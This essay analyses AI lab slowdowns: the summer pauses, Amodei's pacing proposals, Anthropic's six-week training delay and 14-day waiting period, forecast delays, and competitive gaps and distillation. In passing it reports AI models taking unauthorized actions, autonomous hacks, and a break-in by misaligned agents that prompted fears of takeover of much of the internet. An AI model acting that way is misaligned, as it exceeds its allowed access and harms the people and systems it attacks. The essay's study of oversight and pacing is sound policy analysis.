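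The statement seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the summer's pauses, although some people in the industry saw them as its direct result. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a success story for the statement. But Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach, and Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it had wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The statement may have made both companies more willing to talk about their pauses.

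Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify instead of case-by-case decisions.

### Replies to Amodei's essay

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

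Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

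The heads of three rival labs replied within about a day:

- Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, as Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported.
- Musk's reply was "Dario is right", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but called the direction correct, in a post reported in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

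Only Altman's reply promised to match something Anthropic had done. That promise, made within hours, is the best example from that year of one lab's commitment prompting another's. But the presence of evaluators does not in itself slow a lab down. Evaluators can report whether a company keeps a promise to wait, which would make a later agreement easier to trust, but neither company had promised to wait for any particular length of time.

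Altman may not have needed persuading, either. He wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Nine days before the essay, he had told Axios (2026) that he expected alignment and safety work to set OpenAI's pace from then on.

Agreeing then became politically riskier. President Trump rejected pacing, and on September 14 he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech noted that by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had spoken up for the position they had just endorsed. Two weeks later both their companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei describes as advocating steps across the industry similar to his evaluators. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and it later delayed a training run. Musk's three-word endorsement did not commit xAI to anything, and nobody has shown that it led xAI to slow down.

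### Imitation or a shared shock

When two labs pause training within weeks of each other, the second may be following the first, or both may be reacting to the same events. If labs imitate each other, a lab that has had no accident should sometimes pause after a competitor does. Labs that have had accidents of their own should pause regardless of what other labs do if they are all reacting to the same events.

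The summer's pauses look more like responses to a shared shock than like one lab following another, since both labs known to have paused had just had serious incidents. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own on August 18. Anthropic could still have known about OpenAI's pause from Altman's earlier remarks. But on August 14 Anthropic argued that it didn't need to stop, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to be seen following a rival.

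Imitation may explain the publicity about the pauses better than it explains the pauses. OpenAI had just received credit for slowing down, and Nolan thought the two companies were now competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down enough to lose customers. Anthropic then had a good reason to describe a pause it had kept quiet about.

A shock doesn't always lead a lab to pause training, however. Axios reported that every major lab had disclosed cybersecurity incidents that summer, yet only two are known to have stopped any training. Because all the major labs had incidents, there is also no unaffected one to compare those two with.

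A lab's pause can delay the frontier more when other labs have also paused, even if each lab paused for its own reasons. In an invented example, labs A and B would both reach a capability on day 0, and lab C would reach it a week later. Each pause lasts two weeks and delays the lab that takes it by two weeks.

| Labs that pause | Capability arrives | First lab to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| none | day 0 | A and B |
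| A | day 0 | B |
| A and B | day 7 | C |
| A, B and C | day 14 | A and B |

If A pauses alone, it doesn't delay the frontier. If B is pausing anyway, A's pause adds a week of delay, and if B and C are both pausing, it adds two. A lab that has just seen its rivals suffer the same kind of accident therefore has less reason than usual to argue that somebody else will go ahead. But it may not know that its rivals have paused, since labs can pause without telling anyone. If Anthropic had announced its pause when it began, OpenAI would have had more reason to extend its own.

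Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, goes further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the labs aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation is so dangerous that stopping is rational for each of them, and each lab that stops makes it easier for the people at the next one to do the same. Mowshowitz didn't think the danger had reached that point in August, though the break-in had made him less sure. The following month's events give Irving little support. Two labs paused, but no other lab is known to have followed, and the two that paused either resumed most of what they had stopped or moved on to their next release.

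### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting him, or any AI company, decide how fast the industry should go. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. For example, a limit that slows every lab equally would leave the leader in front. He also thinks the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

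Karpf is particularly sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are there at the company's invitation have no such government power behind them. They would work beside people who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the AI industry paid them matching salaries, they would depend on the companies they were checking. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

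Amodei's essay calls for governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf's objection applies well to the pauses. Each company chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to restart, and told the public only afterwards. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* criticized such announcements for letting the companies pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative, although it too described even temporary pauses as a good place to start.

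## Anthropic's delayed training run and waiting period of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model until January. The summer's pauses had followed break-ins by the companies' own models, but Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. He also announced a trial waiting period, during which Anthropic won't use a new model to help build stronger ones. Within two days, forecasters had estimated how much each step would delay dangerous AI, so we can compare each step's length with its likely effect.

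### What Amodei announced

The fullest list of the steps comes from a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Step | Terms |
|---|---|
| Training | pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks |
| Waiting period | for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, no use of it in research to make future models more capable |
| Release | no general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve |
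| Staff | dozens of technical staff already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others now moving |
| Security | restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed |

Smaller-scale research continues. The staff who are moving come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and include several of the company's most senior leaders in capability research. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the steps experiments and does not present them as permanent commitments.

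*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The release pause that CNN reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is separate. It makes customers wait for models that Anthropic has trained or will train, but it does not change the frontier.

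Amodei delayed the run because Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the files that contain everything a model has learned, because anyone who steals them can run the model. He presents all the steps as showing his belief in the federal law he wants. That law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities.

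Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier. That month its newest model had also set the record on Epoch's index. The company therefore risked losing its lead by waiting, but it could sell the strongest model on the market in the meantime.

### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means 90 days, a six-week delay would cut such a lead by 47 percent.

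He is probably right about a single product. The next Claude will be ready about six weeks later than planned, unless Anthropic makes up the time in the later stages of training. Customers who want that model and investors counting on its revenue will have to wait. But the danger comes from what a lab's AI can do, and a lab can keep improving its AI while one training run is delayed.

### How six weeks become two or three days

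The AI Futures Project's median estimate for the delayed run is only two to three days because, as Lifland notes, Anthropic has not stopped its research.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished training run raises a lab's capability score by 10 points and research adds 2 points a month to whatever model the lab is using. A three-month run that starts in mid-November adds its 10 points in mid-February. A run that starts six weeks later adds them at the end of March. By then, research has added about 9 points on either schedule, partly because the later run can use methods researchers developed during the delay. From April on, the lab's score is almost the same on either schedule.

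The delayed lab has still lost something. From mid-February to the end of March its researchers worked with a weaker model, so they got less done. A simple rule gives the size of the loss:

time lost = days without the new model × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the lab does as much in 42 days without it as it would have done in 21 days with it, so it has lost 21 days. If the model would have made research 6 percent faster, the lab has lost about two and a half days. This rule is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but under it, the group's figure is right only if the new run speeds up research by a small amount, about 5 to 8 percent, over what the staff will be using instead.

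That is plausible if Anthropic can keep improving its current models with reinforcement learning. If the next run would have been a bigger leap, making research 25 percent faster, the loss would be more than eight days.

The estimate also covers only the postponed run. It assumes that research continues, but Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical people, some of them very senior, off capability work. Outsiders don't know what share of its researchers that is. Because the supply of chips for experiments also limits research, losing a tenth of the staff would probably slow research by less than a tenth. Even so, the staff moves could easily delay Anthropic by more than the postponed run does.

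### An own delay of about 6 percent

Two or three days is about 6 percent of 42 days. Whether this is a delay to the lab itself or to the frontier depends on what competitors do in the model.

Rivals don't seem to react in this estimate. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) says that the AI Futures Project's model fixes the growth of computing power in advance, and describes a variant that does the same, with growth of about 180 percent a year. In such a model, nobody buys more chips because a competitor has hesitated. Lifland's summary of the estimate also doesn't mention rivals speeding up, slowing down or hiring Anthropic's researchers. The two or three days are therefore best read as Anthropic's own delay, not counting any reaction from rivals.

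A rival could shorten the delay only by reaching the same capability level within those two or three days. If Anthropic leads by more than that, the frontier is delayed by the full two or three days, and pass-through is about 6 percent. If another lab is ahead, pass-through is zero. Competition can therefore remove at most three days of delay, whereas Anthropic's continuing research has already removed about 39, so rivals have very little to do with why the delay is so short.

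Rivals could make the delay longer if they slowed down as well, but that would require them to do something they have not promised.

### How a waiting period works

The 14-day wait delays only the finished model's use in capability research, not its training. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

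A lab's waiting period is hard to observe, and its effect depends on details that a one-sentence promise doesn't settle. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal for a law that came out nineteen days before Amodei's announcement, covers many of these details.

In annawang's design, the developer sends an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The hash is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. The waiting period starts the day the auditor receives the hash, so the developer can't backdate it. Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends. Read literally, its promise doesn't cover earlier versions, and staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced the model.

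During the two-week waiting period, Anthropic prohibits only research "aimed at" improving capabilities, while annawang would prohibit all internal use except safety testing. A new model could presumably still do the company's ordinary programming, some of which will help researchers. Safety research can also produce methods that make models more capable.

**Which models count.** Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A lab that improves its model a little every week could argue that no single version does so. annawang closes this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. A developer who wrongly claims that a model isn't covered would pay a penalty.

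In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one particular checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing harm.

The proposal would start with a wait of perhaps 10 days and lengthen it to as many as 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems in how large groups of agents behave, and in how models behave when they work for a long time or remember earlier tasks. Besides slowing research, the wait gives testers time to look for problems before the model works on its successor. A two-week wait would be much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before its staff used it widely.

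annawang also considered making the wait block the training of the next checkpoint, and decided against it. One reason was that developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. The other was that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that pile up unused and make the next run a bigger jump. That is also why Anthropic's six-week training delay achieves so little.

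### Two weeks, four weeks or 37 days

Lifland, and separately Gould and Bostock, have estimated how much later AI would reach certain milestones if a lab kept to a waiting period throughout the takeoff, when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland's first milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay to superintelligence, which comes later than both.

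| Estimate | Wait | Milestone | Delay | Delay ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 14 days | SAR | about 2 weeks | 1.0 |
| Lifland | 14 days | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | 2.0 |
| Gould and Bostock | 14 days | superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 |
| Lifland | 60 to 90 days | SAR | about 2 months | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Lifland | 60 to 90 days | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Gould and Bostock | 60 days | superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 |

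The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. In both, the delay is longer for later milestones, and they agree fairly well once we allow for this. But both use the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in that model would probably make both wrong.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes, for the 60 to 90 days, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so if its estimate is based on the same assumption, the real delay will be shorter than the estimated two and four weeks.

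The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate of the delay. He assumed that six more generations of Claude stand between today's AI and one that nobody can stop, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. This gives a total of 84 days, which he meant as a generous upper limit. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because research continues during each wait.

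### Why the short wait adds up

On these estimates, a 14-day wait kept up throughout takeoff delays AI about 5 to 14 times as much as the six-week training delay does. The rule for lost time shows how this can happen.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. A 14-day wait then costs 14 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5) days, or 4.7 days. The next model brings another wait and costs another 4.7 days, and after four models the lab is nearly 19 days behind. When the improvements come in many small steps and the wait applies to all of them, the total is roughly

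time lost = length of the wait × ln(final research speed ÷ starting research speed)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If research becomes ten times faster on the way to superintelligence, ln 10 is 2.3. A 14-day wait then costs about 32 days and a 60-day wait about 138. Gould and Bostock's results of 37 and 126 days come from a far more detailed model, but they are close.

The rule also explains the pattern in the table. Research has sped up more by later milestones, so a lab loses more speed by waiting. The long wait produces a smaller multiple because it slows progress enough to reduce how far the model on hold is ahead of the one in use.

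The training delay keeps Anthropic from using one gain for 42 days, and Lifland estimates that this gain makes research perhaps 6 percent faster. The waiting period is shorter, at 14 days, but it applies to every gain, and together those gains may make research ten times as fast.

This advantage depends on Anthropic continuing the waits. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for TED-AI is July 2027, about eight months after the announcement. In ronbodkin's variant, AI gets better much more slowly at judging which research results will hold up in real use, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. By the rule above, the waits would not be much less effective if AI took longer to reach the same research speed. But to get the full delay, Anthropic would have to continue its experiment for more than two years, including the final months, when each two-week wait would hold back the most powerful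 models it had ever built.

Gould and Bostock point out that even the longer waits fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The 60-day wait would provide about 16% of a year, and the 14-day wait about 4%.

Like the estimate for the training run, these estimates measure the delay to Anthropic itself if only Anthropic waits. If that delay were four weeks, a competitor two weeks behind Anthropic with no waiting period would limit the frontier's delay to two weeks. Lifland's longer estimates are for a rule that Amodei wants governments to impose on every frontier company, so a domestic rival could not shorten the delay in the same way.

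### Investors, critics and supporters

Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. A week earlier it had dipped below its $83 IPO price. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do Anthropic serious commercial harm. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have liked other parts of the essay, such as a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. But a rise would be surprising if six weeks were half of Anthropic's lead.

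Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, set the announcement against mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once considered its closest ally. Much of that community responded that Anthropic was doing too little. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and the 14-day wait "non-negligible", partly because it lets a company practise slowing down this way. He would make the wait longer and limit the computing power that labs may use for AI research. His group had earlier suggested that only AIs trained at least nine months ago be allowed to help with such research.

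Häggström was much harsher. He had compared Amodei's September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the new essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. His main objection is that Amodei wants waits of 60 to 90 days but will impose only 14 on his own company unless its competitors have to wait too. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

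His view belongs to a wider argument over whether the labs should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had replied in its favour. A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei by supposing that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, but this argument only compares racing with quitting. If Anthropic is months ahead, neither a six-week delay nor a two-week wait would give another lab the lead, so the same numbers are also consistent with a longer wait.

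The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports waiting periods but would also require that the public have used a model for at least 90 days before a lab uses it to build its successor. He argues that a lab that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model has even less reason to let that model build the next one, unseen, in its own data centres. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen as research speeds up, because preparing a product for customers takes time away from research, and a lab may earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model.

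Under the announced rules, Anthropic can start using a new model for capability research after 14 days while keeping it from the public until its classifiers improve. This is the gap that worries Patel. Under his condition, every week of the release pause would also delay the model's use in research, which would give the company a strong reason to improve its classifiers quickly. But the condition would also push labs to release dangerous models sooner. Patel would therefore let them take the time to make a model safe before release, and would have public versions refuse to help with frontier AI research.

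### OpenAI

One part of Mowshowitz's commentary on the essay is headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Altman had already said in September that he agreed with pacing. But as of early December, OpenAI was not known to have matched either the six-week delay or the 14-day wait.

The commenter who defended Amodei also wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn, but gave no evidence for the figure. If the figure is right, neither company gained on the other, and Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have if OpenAI had been moving at full speed. OpenAI would also have slowed down because of its own problems, as it did in the summer, rather than to follow Anthropic's example.

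A matching waiting period at OpenAI would be a better sign of influence than another statement of support. It would set OpenAI back by weeks of progress over the takeoff, and Anthropic has published terms that OpenAI could copy. After only a few days, it is too early to conclude that OpenAI won't follow.

### What January can show

Amodei has said he could delay the run further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will judge its own progress, so a start in January would not show that an outsider would also have been satisfied.

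If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the run was originally due between November 20 and November 30, and would now start between January 1 and January 11. When Amodei announced the delay, at most ten days of it had passed, and Anthropic had only promised the rest.

Outsiders can't see a training run begin. If Anthropic says nothing in January, it may have started the run or postponed it again. Outsiders won't be able to tell from the model's release date either, because they don't know when it would otherwise have come out.

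It is also hard to tell whether November was ever a firm date. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for their later training stages anyway. In that case, the six weeks would be an ordinary gap between runs. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false announcement, and a third commenter thought Anthropic would be giving up trust for a very small gain. Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes the original schedule. Better evidence would be a dated plan from before the decision, or records showing that Anthropic left some chip capacity idle in December or moved it to safety work.

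The evaluators Anthropic has let into the company are best placed to check whether it delayed the training run. They have nearly the same access as employees, so they could ask for the old schedule, confirm the new start date and see whether the 100 staff had changed jobs. The public can check the release pause, because it would end if Anthropic put a new frontier model on general sale.

Observers will probably learn little about the waiting period in January, because the first wait begins only when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The postponed run won't produce such a model for some time after it starts. To verify that wait, the evaluators would need to know the day training ended and the day a capability researcher first used the model.

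## Whether the leader's restraint matters more than a trailing lab's

When Anthropic announced its delayed training run, its newest model had held the record on Epoch's index for three weeks. If a company in fourth place had announced the same delay, hardly anyone would have expected it to change when dangerous capabilities arrive. With known arrival dates and no spillovers, only a delay by the leader delays the frontier, and by at most the length of its lead, as in the earlier example with two labs.

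But no lab knows when it will reach a capability, let alone when its rivals will. The leader's training run may fail, or the second lab may find a better method. A lab that looks second today therefore has some chance of getting there first, so its restraint has some value, and the leader's restraint is often worth less than the rule suggests.

### Three equal labs

Suppose three evenly matched labs are working towards the same capability. Each has the same small chance of success in any month, however long it has been trying, and would need 36 months on average if it worked alone. With all three trying, the first success comes three times as fast, after 12 months on average.

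Now one lab pauses for the first six months. The other two would together need 18 months on average, and the chance that neither succeeds during the pause is e^(−6/18), or about 72 percent. After that all three are working again, and the average remaining wait is 12 months. This gives

average arrival = 18 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) + 12 × e^(−1/3) = 5.1 + 8.6 = 13.7 months

The 5.1 months are the average wait during the pause, counting cases where the wait ends early because another lab succeeds. The 8.6 months are the further 12-month wait multiplied by the 72 percent chance that no other lab succeeds during the pause. The pause delays the frontier by 1.7 months, or 28 percent of the pause's length. If the lab leaves for good, the average wait rises to 18 months.

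The 1.7 months can also be calculated from the pausing lab's chance of being first, which was one in three before the pause. In the cases where it would have been first, its pause delays the frontier by six months or by its lead, whichever is shorter, and this averages 5.1 months. In all other cases the pause changes nothing, so the expected delay is a third of 5.1 months, or 1.7. The simple rule still holds in every possible future, and the expected delay is the average over those futures.

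If a lab's delay is short compared with the likely gaps between labs, the expected frontier delay is roughly that delay multiplied by the lab's chance of being first. This rule of thumb doesn't depend on a constant chance of success. The leader's restraint matters more than a trailing lab's because the leader is more likely to be first.

The three-lab model also assumes that labs don't benefit from past work, although real training programmes build on earlier ones. It assumes that their luck is independent, although a chip shortage or a hard scientific problem could hold up all of them. Finally, it assumes that the rivals carry on exactly as before and that the pausing lab loses the full six months. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't fit that last assumption, since forecasters expect it to set the company back by only two or three days. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, this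 delays the frontier by little more than a day on average.

Pauses by several labs also delay the frontier by more than the sum of their separate effects. One lab's six-month pause delays it by 1.7 months, a second lab's adds 2.0, and a third's adds 2.3, which brings the total to the full six months.

### A leader that might lose

The same calculation works for unequal labs. If the leader alone would need 24 months on average and the other two would need 48 months each, the first success still comes after 12 months on average.

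| Who pauses for six months | Its chance of being first | Average arrival | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | does not apply | 12.0 months | does not apply |
| the leader | 50% | 14.7 months | 44% |
| one trailing lab | 25% | 13.3 months | 21% |

The leader's pause delays the frontier about twice as much as a trailing lab's, but a trailing lab's pause also causes some delay.

A constant chance of success exaggerates the uncertainty, because labs usually know roughly when a model will be ready. In a case between the two extremes, lab A is due in month 12 and lab B in month 15, as in the earlier example, but each date has an independent error with a standard deviation of three months. Lab A then finishes first 76 percent of the time.

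| Delay | Pass-through if dates are certain | Pass-through if dates are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A, two months | 100% | 68% |
| A, six months | 50% | 50% |
| B, two months | 0% | 18% |
| B, six months | 0% | 10% |

B's pass-through falls as its delay grows because the first weeks of waiting eliminate most of its chance of winning. All these numbers are invented, but they show that an estimate needs to compare the size of the lead with the uncertainty in the labs' schedules.

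### How far apart the labs are

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that they lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months. Amodei has a reason to describe the race as close, because small gaps help his case that six weeks is a large sacrifice. Outside measurements mostly match his figures.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record on Epoch AI's index, five points above GPT-6 Astra and eight above Gemini 4 Argon. We can convert those points to months using Epoch's finding that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. At that rate, Fable 5.2 was about two and a half months ahead of GPT-6 Astra and four months ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

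OpenAI took much less than two and a half months to respond. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on Epoch's index. Fable 5.2 is also first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in the combined ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

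Different companies lead in different skills. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own test of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement. The other results in the table come from Artificial Analysis.

| Late-2026 test | Leader |
|---|---|
| Combined ranking | Anthropic |
| Physics reasoning | Anthropic |
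| Factual knowledge | Anthropic |
| Scientific research by agents | OpenAI |
| Building interactive 3D scenes | OpenAI, 1318 to 1271 |
| Robotics | OpenAI, 79 to 75 |
| GDPx | OpenAI |

Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, as was its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch has since revised its scoring method, so these figures can't be compared directly with the ones above.

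A lab can therefore lead in one capability and trail in another, so its restraint would delay the frontier by different amounts in each. If OpenAI had held back on software engineering in late 2026, it would probably not have delayed the frontier, because Anthropic was already ahead. In cybersecurity, neither company could have delayed the frontier much alone in October, when Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 171. Larger leads occur in single skills, as when Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

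The Chinese labs are further back, but estimates vary. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, put the gap at several months or more. The gap looked smaller in July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose and published those benchmarks itself, but Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind the same two models.

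All these gaps compare released models, and they can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on Epoch's index in early September, 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra. By mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon had cut the gap to three points. At the rate above, those nine points represent about four and a half months of progress. Google is unlikely to have made that much progress in six weeks, so the September gap was probably due in part to which model it had chosen to release.

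Leads are so short and so hard to measure that at least three American companies have a serious chance of reaching the next capability first. A short delay at one of them would delay the frontier by perhaps a third to a half as long. A Chinese lab is much less likely to be first, so its restraint would directly delay the frontier much less.

### What followers copy

These estimates assume that a follower keeps to its schedule whatever the leader does. But a follower that copies the leader will slow down too. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues expect an industry-wide American slowdown to delay China as well, by an amount that depends on how much Chinese companies copy American ones.

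Anthropic has given the most specific figures. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

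The accusations concern how much the companies copied, not how much they learned from it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes Reuters' search for evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

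A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure for how much distillation contributed. Both have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter American controls and the opposing view protects the reputation of Chinese engineers.

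*America First*, an essay on the same dispute, takes the sensible middle position that Kimi K3 definitely borrows something from American models, but that Chinese labs also invented several techniques American labs now use. The essay suggests that no one can say how much each factor contributes. It also points out that if Chinese labs depend on frontier models for their progress, they may be unable to take over when the public American models stop improving.

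Some of the copying doesn't need the newest model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier, to train a smaller model to coordinate programming agents. Many Chinese developers also use distillation to make small, cheap systems for factories and other businesses, according to AsiaOne. A leader that withheld its next model would not disturb this work. It would mainly affect the few companies trying to catch up with the frontier.

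### How much longer a leader can wait

Copying can be added to the simple rule with one number. Suppose each month of delay at the leader delays the follower by *k* months, where *k* is between 0 and 1. The leader can then wait for

lead ÷ (1 − *k*)

before the follower overtakes it. With the average American lead of seven months, that is seven months if the follower copies nothing, a little over nine if *k* is a quarter, and 14 if *k* is a half. If *k* is 1, the follower never overtakes, because it can't get past the model it copies.

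The formula fits a halt by all American companies better than a halt by one. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI, two months behind, carries on, a Chinese lab that had been distilling Claude can distil OpenAI's model instead. The model it learns from is then at most two months worse, so if *k* is a half, the lab loses about one month. That loss doesn't delay the frontier, because OpenAI still reaches each capability level before the Chinese lab. Lifland and colleagues' argument is a good one for an industry-wide rule, but it adds very little to the case for one leader slowing down alone.

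China could take longer to assume the lead than the seven-month gap suggests, for two reasons. The first is its smaller supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The second is that following is easier than leading, so a lab that trails by seven months while it can see what works would probably need longer to find the same methods by itself.

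The companies can also reduce copying without slowing down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. The commenter gives no measurements, and Z.ai's and Moonshot's results from the summer and autumn don't obviously support the claim. If the commenter is right, the American lead over China is growing, but future American restraint will slow Chinese labs less, because they will already be copying less from American models.

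Leading labs also learn from trailing ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A Chinese lab that stopped publishing its models and methods might therefore slow American companies slightly, even if it had no chance of reaching the frontier first.

### Pressure from behind

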